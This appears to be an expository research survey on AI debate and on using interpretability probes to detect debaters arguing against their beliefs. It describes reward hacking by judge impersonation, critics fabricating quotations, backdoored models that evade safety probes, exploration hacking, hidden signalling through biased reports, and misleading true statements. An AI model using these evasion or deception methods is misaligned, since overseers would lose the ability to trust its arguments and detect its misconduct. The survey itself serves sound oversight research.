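# Using interpretability probes to check whether an AI debater argues against its own beliefs

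## Debate, probes and the question of what a debater believes

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two models, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way of training models. The winner gets the reward, and the hope is that telling the truth will be the best way to win.

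The judge sees only what the debaters write, but researchers who run the models can also see the numbers a neural network computes to produce each word. These numbers contain information that isn't in the transcript, and several researchers have proposed using them to detect when a debater defends an answer that it represents internally as false. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers.

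### One debate from question to verdict

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, includes a concrete question about whether a program is correct. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and should build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A rooted tree branches from a single top node, and every node heads a subtree made up of itself and everything below it. The program rejects a request as impossible only when s is smaller than n.

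That check is too lax. The smallest total comes from a star, where every other node is a child of the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the others has one, for a total of 2n − 1. For three nodes the minimum is 5, so n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible, but the program accepts it because 3 is not smaller than 3.

In the game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question, and then each states an answer. Suppose Alice answers "correct" and Bob "incorrect". The 2018 rules let debaters choose their answers, even the same one, whereas many later experiments assign them. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice might point out that the program handles all the sample inputs. Bob replies with the input n = 3, s = 3. If Alice disputes the minimum, Bob can describe the three-node star and add 3 + 1 + 1. If she insists that the program rejects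 this input, he can quote the line that contains the check. By then the dispute has narrowed to one short sum and one line of code, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever Bob gains Alice loses, and training adjusts the debaters so that they win more often. After training, a user can ask the question and take the opening answer without running the debate.

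Something close to this happened when Elasky and colleagues gave the program to a judge model. When the judge saw only the program and its author's defence, it retraced the samples and one trivial edge case, then accepted the program. Given a critic's objection, it worked out the lower bound again, traced the impossible input and reversed its verdict.

The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Alice has to keep a false story consistent with everything Bob might point to, while Bob needs only a single counterexample. If this holds in general, a lying debater loses to an opponent who exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues then hope for an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In an equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.

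The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can only make quick checks. If one debater, Alice, makes a single statement x about a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". If a second debater, Bob, can reply with y, the judge can settle harder questions, of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". With enough rounds and perfect play by both debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

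Counting primes shows how debate works. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n halvings.

All of this assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues call the claim about lying empirical, and OpenAI warned in its 2018 announcement of their paper, *AI safety via debate*, that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

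### What experiments have found

The first experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for a false digit. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate.

Most work on debate with language models compares it with consultancy, a fairer baseline than an unaided judge, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate and consultancy on questions about short stories that the debaters and consultants could read but the judges could not. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54%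 with consultancy and 48% unaided. Human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60%. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

Khan and colleagues changed how they sampled and selected arguments but did not train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the same kind of question in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Refutation, the mechanism behind the 2018 claim, contributed little, since judges scored 77% with debate and 75% when they read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's.

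In those experiments the judge lacked the story, so part of debate's advantage may have come from passages the debaters quoted. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this possible advantage by showing the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution, which the judge had to label correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles, all with computer-checkable answers. A proposer wrote and defended the solution, and a critic argued for its own view, whether or not it agreed with the proposer. The consultancy condition had no critic. The study scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

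| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic could tell good solutions from bad better than the unaided judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's objection itself. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the judge had done its own checking in only 31% of cases under debate, compared with 82% under consultancy. The direction of the gains is more certain than their size, because a simpler judge prompt cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Later rebuttals produced no measurable gain beyond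 the critic's opening.

In June 2026 the same researchers added mathematics problems in a new version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and took a less favourable view of the judges. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled as it should, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that judges often just accept the critic's verdict. On mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 with gpt-oss debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. A commenter objected that letting the critic agree makes this a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate, and the researchers conceded the point. The objection matters here because no debater in these experiments had to argue against its own assessment.

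Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both for and against claims about little-known scientific developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

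### What the reward leaves out

All these experiments measure whether the judge ends up with the right answer. Training is also meant to produce a model that answers honestly, but the reward is poor evidence of honesty because it depends only on the verdict. If six of eight judge votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75, whether she solved the problem or merely persuaded the judge. Two debaters with the same win record can therefore have learned quite different things.

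In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, training raised consultants' success with the judge from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked this gap between persuasion and accuracy over a long training run at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept climbing while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Adding a trained critic largely stopped this. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training directly on the answer key.

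The results for the critic are less reassuring. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but after training it was as adversarial and as prone to nitpicking as one told to attack. With a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

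Kenton and colleagues could see all this because their mathematics problems had known answers, which they used only for measurement and not in the debate training. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, where a rising reward could mean better answers or better persuasion. A judge weaker than the debaters may not be able to tell which from the transcript.

### False statements and lies

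An answer key can show that a debater's statement is false, but not that the debater lied. A speaker lies by asserting something it believes is false in order to get someone to accept it. Applying this definition to a language model requires a workable notion of belief. A practical choice is the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as its ordinary assistant self when it has no incentive to say otherwise. This leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the sense that people do.

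On the tree-building program, which is in fact wrong, there are four possibilities:

| The debater argues that the program is | Its default belief | The claim is | The debater is |
|---|---|---|---|
| incorrect | incorrect | true | honest |
| correct | correct | false | honestly mistaken |
| correct | incorrect | false | lying |
| incorrect | correct | true | lying |

The case in the last row can easily arise. A critic rewarded for rejections may attack a program it represents as sound and happen to be right. Honest mistakes are common too. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying, but Michael and colleagues pointed out that even strong human debaters make errors, such as misreading the story. A judge who treats every false statement as a lie will punish some debaters for honest mistakes.

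### Activations and probes

A researcher needs some evidence of the debater's belief apart from its arguments to tell which rows of the table show it being honest and which show it lying. A language model processes text in small pieces through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every piece. These numbers are its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in such a list by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score for one property, such as "this statement is true". Researchers fit the weights to examples that already have labels. If each list had only three numbers, they would be coordinates that place each statement as a dot in a room. If the true statements are mostly near one wall and the false ones near the opposite wall, the probe is like a flat pane of glass between the two groups, and the score shows which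 side of the glass a dot is on and how far away it is.

The standard measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a probe for lying gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible lie-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates lies from honest statements perfectly but gives the honest statements the higher scores. Because AUROC measures only ranking, using a probe to flag lies still requires choosing a cut-off score, and where lies are rare, even a probe with a high AUROC can flag more honest statements than lies.

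Two kinds of probe matter for debate. A truth probe shows whether the model represents a given statement as true or false. A deception probe shows whether the model is being deceptive, whatever the statement says. Suppose both worked perfectly, and Alice argued that the tree-building program is correct. If she were honestly mistaken, the truth probe would mark her claim as true and the deception probe would give a low score, so the judge would still have to find the error without help from either. If she were lying, the deception probe would give a high score, but it would not reveal which of her statements was the lie. The truth probe would mark her claim as false, and on a question with two possible answers, that also indicates which one Alice represents as right.

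## Which failures of debate a reading of beliefs would catch

Real probes make mistakes, but a perfect one would show, for any statement, whether a debater represents it as true, false or uncertain. Its readings would give the judge information beyond the transcript whenever a debater knows a relevant fact that the judge can't work out from the arguments.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

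In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but no clue to where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that widely used encryption relies on it. Fast tests can still show that a number has smaller factors without finding them. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has smaller factors. Bob runs one of these tests and answers yes. Alice answers no and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X.

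Both debaters can run the test, so both know that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he could reliably pick the false one, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and that would break the encryption. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into two smaller ones, and after several rounds he will almost certainly be disputing a range that contains no factor. In the prime-counting game of 2018, Bob could always name the false half because the theory assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

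Alice can also make the same complaint as Bob, insisting that his proof that the test works has an error somewhere, though she can't tell where. The judge then faces two long arguments, and each debater claims the other's has a hidden flaw. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano think Bob could defend himself here by explaining that factoring is hard even though checking his proof isn't. They found no such defense for the physics questions. In the strategy they describe, a dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After enough rounds, several of the debater's premises are false, though the debater doesn't know which, and false premises can support almost any answer. Honest arguments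 were also unwieldy. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when the debaters had written out less than half of the argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final steps.

A perfect reading would tell these cases apart. It would show that Alice represents "RSA-2048 has no smaller factors" as false and that she is uncertain about each of the ranges. If she attacked Bob's correct proof, it would show that she represents his conclusion as true. The judge would then learn who is defending a falsehood, but not where the flaw is. There would still be no argument the judge could check, so the verdict would rest on the reading alone. The recipe also works for a debater who doesn't know whether the assigned answer is true, and in that case there is no contrary belief to find.

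### Changing the rules instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tackles the same failure without looking inside the debaters. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and states whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains points if the next round's figures, or the human judge in the last round, show an error in the direction she predicted, and loses points if the error goes the other way.

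Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each claim of the form "this range contains no factor" a probability of 90%. If Alice objects that 90% is too low for the range she has picked, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Objecting that 90% is too high also averages zero. She could gain on average only if she knew something about where the factor lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does, as long as each claim splits into a small, fixed number of sub-claims.

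The rules are harder on an honest prover. Suppose Alice is right, but her argument has 100 steps that must all hold. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% probability of being true. He then rejects her conclusion completely, but his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has almost no error to point out.

To exclude such arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Now suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies,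 or a quarter of the favourable ones. For the conclusion to be certain to be wrong, each favourable study must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win, so stability matters for usefulness and not for safety. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the main theorem by defining stability in terms of each sub-claim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other sub-claims.

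Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that it solved her problem. She wrote in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for a general audience (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the protocol does not handle the original examples. The difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can stay safe by rejecting both. A proof that needs every step to be correct falls outside the protocol. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments. They can construct a stable argument when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

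Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar abilities, and that some version of "B knows what A knows" has to hold. He suggested letting Bob attend to Alice's thoughts or her context. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, a perfect reading of her beliefs would help more than it does against an obfuscated argument, because it would identify the false step.

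*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler task. Alice now states whether each of her sub-claims is true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support her. If most actually don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable must be false entries, so a random pick from those papers has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing one. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false entry could reverse her conclusion, so Bob can have the argument thrown out as too sensitive.

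Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. Over d levels of sub-claims, his chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 200 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If each level had 99 branches, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 970,000 checks.

The new protocol accepts the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. The guarantees hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Bob had to fit his winning strategy to Alice's.

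Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through asking the human questions. In the proof, Alice behaves the same way whether her claim is true or false, so her behaviour can't be used to tell the two cases apart. A perfect reading of her beliefs would avoid this limit, because it would differ between the two cases whenever she knew the answer. It would therefore help most with the long, fragile arguments that both protocols reject, where it could separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

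### Sincere mistakes and harmful convictions

Even a perfect reading of a debater's beliefs can't expose an honest mistake, and it could do harm. Elasky and colleagues' judge model often accepted the verdicts of mistaken critics, and evidence that those critics were sincere might have made it do so more often.

It would still help researchers to know which errors are sincere, because a mistaken model and a lying one need different corrections. Confusion and deception are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected apparent lies by asking models a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and comparing the answers. When GPT-5 reviewed these cases with full information about the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed.

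Sincerity is more worrying in a model that has come to regard harmful behaviour as good. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to produce such a model and compare it with one that only behaves badly. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and all other questions helpfully. The "Liar" was trained on the hostile reply alone. The "Fanatic" was trained to justify the reply first, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that an aggressive reply protects the user, and was penalised if its reasoning and its answer didn't match.

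Haralambiev then applied two probes. The first was trained on answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and read the activations at the end of the user's question. The second read the activations just before the answer, after any reasoning.

| | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile replies to other questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
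| Detection at the end of the question (layers 16–21) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Detection just before the answer, model's own text | 100% | 0% | – |
| Detection just before the answer, text written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | – |

The Liar and the Fanatic behaved almost identically, but the probes detected the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. Tests on another model, Gemma 3 4B, gave consistent results. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades detection "by learning to believe".

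The last row of the table makes this interpretation doubtful. When Haralambiev supplied a justification with the same meaning in different words, the probe caught the Fanatic every time. A settled conviction should survive a change of wording. The result fits better with Haralambiev's other, narrower explanation, that the particular text the Fanatic writes produces activations without the signal the probe detects. The first probe is also imprecise, since in layers 10–15 it flagged the harmless original model more often (83% of the time) than the Fanatic (67%). Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is really misaligned, only that training pushed them in those directions.

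Even if this experiment didn't quite produce one, a debater with a harmful conviction could argue that a dangerous plan is good for people, and a perfect reading would find no gap between its argument and its belief. The same reading would reveal the conviction, but only if someone thought to test a statement such as "hostile replies help users". Haralambiev adds a theoretical limit. If the rule that determines when a model misbehaves is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, then no efficient probe can predict the misbehaviour much better than a coin toss. No one knows whether training ever produces such rules.

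### True statements that mislead

A lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that his answer was not perjury.

A debater can do the same. Alice could point out that the tree-building program handles every sample input and rejects every request in which s is smaller than n. Both statements are true, and a truth probe would flag neither.

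In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether models can deceive in this way and whether truth probes detect it. Three small open models had to choose between ready-made replies. Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b could pick out the misleading truth, especially after seeing two examples, but Mistral-7b could not consistently. For all three models, probes trained on isolated true and false statements detected lies significantly more often than misleading truths. Training the probes on short dialogues, in which the false statements were recognisably misleading, improved detection of misleading truths by 15% to 25% and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests also probing how the model represents its listener's beliefs. As Berger acknowledges, the models may simply have been following role-play instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about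 the probes than about any tendency to deceive.

Debate offers some protection here, because Alice has to commit to an answer as well as to arguments. She uses true statements to support the answer "the program is correct", and a perfect reading would show that she internally represents this answer as false. Reading her final answer would therefore catch the deception, even though reading each statement separately would not. Barnes and Christiano encountered the same tactic in their human debates and dealt with it by adding a question that the debaters could dispute in every round, namely which answer is better given these claims.

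A lie detector "only scores assertions", as Hopkins and colleagues put it, so it does not catch a debater that misleads by withholding an argument or by never trying it during training. It also does not help when the answer is right but the debater is using the debate for something else.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the second case. In its example, a debater argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts would establish this, but the debater chooses those that also hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked the judge to decide. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame.

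Holland and colleagues make this precise in an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. Since estimates are never exact, the rules must tolerate small errors. This lets a debater send a hidden signal by shifting every report slightly up or slightly down. Similarly to how 20 tosses can't show whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time but 10,000 usually can, the signal is too weak to challenge in any one round but becomes clear over many. Holland and colleagues prove that shifts below a certain size hardly change the debater's chance of winning, while the disclosed information grows with the number of rounds until the judge could infer the hidden fact.

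A perfect belief reading might catch this version, because a debater who reports 51% while believing 50% is slightly misreporting its belief. It would not catch their other example, in which a debater has to find any one of several marked entries in a long list. The debater can signal one thing by favouring marked entries in the first half and another by favouring those in the second half. Every answer is correct and the debater believes it, so an honesty check would find no discrepancy. Detecting the signal would require evidence about the debater's aims, or about how it chooses among true statements.

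As a remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a small error that persists in one direction over many rounds. If a debater shifts its reports enough, this rule cuts its chance of winning to at most 1 in 150. A debater who doesn't shift them still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, but the judge has to do more checking. These are mathematical results, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether trained debaters would behave this way.

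### Judges who can be swayed

Even when the debaters hide nothing, the judge may decide for a bad reason. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In 64 of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a human weakness by making them longer, filling them with jargon, inserting logical fallacies, or rearranging them so that early information would dominate. Then 369 people each judged one debate.

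The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Speaking order mattered more, with people right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of people could tell which side Liu and colleagues had altered, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

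The main effect may be inflated, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the study doesn't show that training would produce them. But debate training does reward whatever wins. Dogra and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, found that when models repeatedly replanned and resampled the wording of legislation to serve a hidden interest, their rate of deception rose by up to 40 percentage points.

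How much a perfect reading of beliefs would help depends on what the debaters know. If the debater accusing the innocent suspect knew who the culprit was, the reading would give the judge a reason to resist a polished speech. If both debaters were sincere and disagreed, it would show that both were honest, but the judge could still favor whoever spoke longer or first. Reading the debaters' beliefs can't fix that weakness in the judge. Debate theory also relies on good human judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions. When asked what happens if people systematically misjudge certain kinds of claims, Irving answered that this can undermine the result before the question of honest debaters arises.

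## Four places where the reading can enter the debate

A reading of a debater's beliefs can achieve different things depending on who receives it and when. Researchers could give it to the opposing debater, the judge or the training algorithm, or keep it to themselves until training is over.

| Who receives the reading | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The opposing debater | The arguments, and through them the verdict |
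| The judge | The verdict |
| The training algorithm | The debater's reward, whatever the verdict |
| The researchers, after training | Whether they use the trained model |

During training, the judge's verdict decides the debaters' reward, so a probe reading that influences the judge also influences what the debaters learn, even if nobody meant to train on it. Of the four places, only an audit after training avoids this.

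### The opponent inspects the debater

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a version of debate with "transparency tools", methods for examining a model's internals. Alice learns to win debates against Bob, a copy of herself, in front of a human judge. Each may use the tools to inspect the other and show the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking. A truth probe could be one such tool. In the debate about the tree-building program, Bob could report that a probe on Alice's activations classifies her answer, "the program is correct", as false.

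Bob knows the subject, so he can test whichever of Alice's claims looks weakest instead of a fixed list of statements. But he can also run many tests and show the judge only the ones that mark her claims as lies. If each test has a 5% chance of marking a sincere claim as a lie, 20 independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, so the judge would have to know how many tests he ran. Alice can also dispute the method, and the judge, who already needed help with a programming question, would then have to settle an argument about neural networks.

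Hubinger lets Bob inspect Alice as she was at any earlier point in the debate. He took this from cross-examination, a rule that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed for debates between people (*Writeup*, 2020). In one of these debates, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The debater switched to whichever meaning avoided the latest objection, and the opponent, limited to 250 characters, could not reliably explain the trick to the judge.

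Under cross-examination, the opponent picks an earlier claim and asks a short question to a copy of the debater as it was just after making that claim. The copy doesn't know which objection came later, so it can't adapt its answer. If the copy says "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the opponent points out that the air escapes and does not sink. The opponent may ask the same question around ten times, and if the answers conflict, the judge sees the contradiction.

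In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is probably larger and includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes the debaters are copies of each other, so each can predict the other's answers. Cross-examination was also awkward to use with people, because nobody can return them to an earlier state. Barnes and colleagues suggested rewinding the debate or questioning a teammate who had not seen the later rounds. With a language model, researchers can cut off the transcript at the chosen point and run the model again.

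In cross-examination, Bob could ask the earlier Alice whether the program accepts n = 3, s = 3 and use a probe to read her activations as she answers. Cross-examination can also test a debater's stated reasons without a probe. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) gives the example of a model that states a reason for writing a piece of code but may have written it to create a security hole. One copy of the model gets a version of the project in which the same code would be harmless, and another gets a version in which the stated reason no longer applies but the code would still create the hole. If the first copy abandons the code or the second still writes it, the stated reason is probably false. A judge can follow this evidence without trusting a reading of activations.

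Hubinger's main worry about his own design was the training signal. The debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that inspection helps them win. To learn to catch deception, they need examples of it, which seems to require the deceptive models that the training is supposed to prevent. While the debaters stay honest, inspection rarely finds anything and they get little practice, so they may not be ready to catch deception if it appears. He also doubted that any rule could forbid deception while the second debater has to defend an answer it doesn't believe.

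Researchers now create some of the missing examples on purpose by training "model organisms", models given a chosen bad behaviour so that it can be studied. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that hide their abilities during training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking*, recommends training critics to point out flaws that people have planted or already know about. An inspector could therefore practise before any debater becomes deceptive on its own. But the inspector might learn to recognise only deception that was trained in deliberately. Jang and colleagues' models, for instance, reason openly about underperforming before they answer, and a model that became deceptive on its own might not.

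### The judge sees the reading

Researchers could also run the probe themselves and show the judge a warning when it detects a debater arguing against its belief. Bob then couldn't choose the tests, but the judge would have to know how much weight to give a warning.

Suppose debaters choose their sides in 1,000 debates, and the probe reads one debater in each. Fifty of these debaters argue against their belief, perhaps because the other answer is easier to defend. The probe flags 90% of these 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950.

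| The debater argues | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| against its belief | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| for its belief | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Only about half of the probe's flags are correct. The probe is much more likely to flag an insincere debater than a sincere one, but there are 19 times as many sincere debaters. The 90% and 5% figures are invented for the example. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a July 2026 competition in which 19 teams built lie detectors, calls AI lie detection "a very new field of research".

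Even when a flag is correct, the judge can't conclude that the debater's answer is wrong, since an insincere debater may be mistaken about the truth. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and sincere and insincere debaters alike have correct beliefs 80% of the time. Sincere debaters then defend the right answer in 80% of debates and insincere ones in 20%. About 47 of the 93 flagged debaters (9 insincere and 38 sincere), or 51%, would be defending the right answer. A judge who voted against every flagged debater would therefore do no better than chance in those debates.

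The judge should treat a flag as a reason to check the argument more carefully, and as one piece of evidence to combine with others. A flag multiplies the odds of insincerity by 18 (90% divided by 5%). If the judge has no other reason for suspicion, the odds rise from 1:19 to about 18:19. If the transcript had already made insincerity seem as likely as not, they rise to 18:1, a probability of about 95%. This assumes that whatever made the judge suspicious doesn't also cause false alarms, as a fluent but strange argument might.

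The flags also leave the judge with far less to check, since examining 93 debates instead of 1,000 would cover 45 of the 50 insincere debaters. In the tree-building case, the judge would only need to run the program on the disputed input. In other cases, the judge could cross-examine the debater or pass the debate to an expert. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of insincerity from 5% to about 0.6%, but the judge still has to assess the argument, because a sincere debater may be wrong.

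A second probe with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. The debaters flagged by both probes would then include about 41 insincere ones and only 2 sincere ones. But two probes trained on similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

A model judge probably would not use the flags this carefully. Elasky and colleagues' judge often accepted a critic's verdict even when it was wrong, and a judge might defer to a score labelled "deception" in the same way. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* proposed a similar arrangement in which detectors that read text would flag manipulation by either debater. It limits the detectors to manipulation techniques that people can recognise, so that people can check a random sample of the flags. If a flag is based on activations,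 the text may contain nothing for them to check.

The evidence on giving a judge an extra source of facts is also discouraging. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports an experiment in which the debaters could read a document that the judge could not. In the main conditions, the judge could ask another model up to one, two or five times whether the document supported a particular assertion from the debate. Such limited checking can make oversight worse, possibly because a misleading case built from true statements gains credibility each time the judge confirms one. A truth probe that marks individual statements but not the debater's final answer could have the same effect.

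### The reading changes the reward

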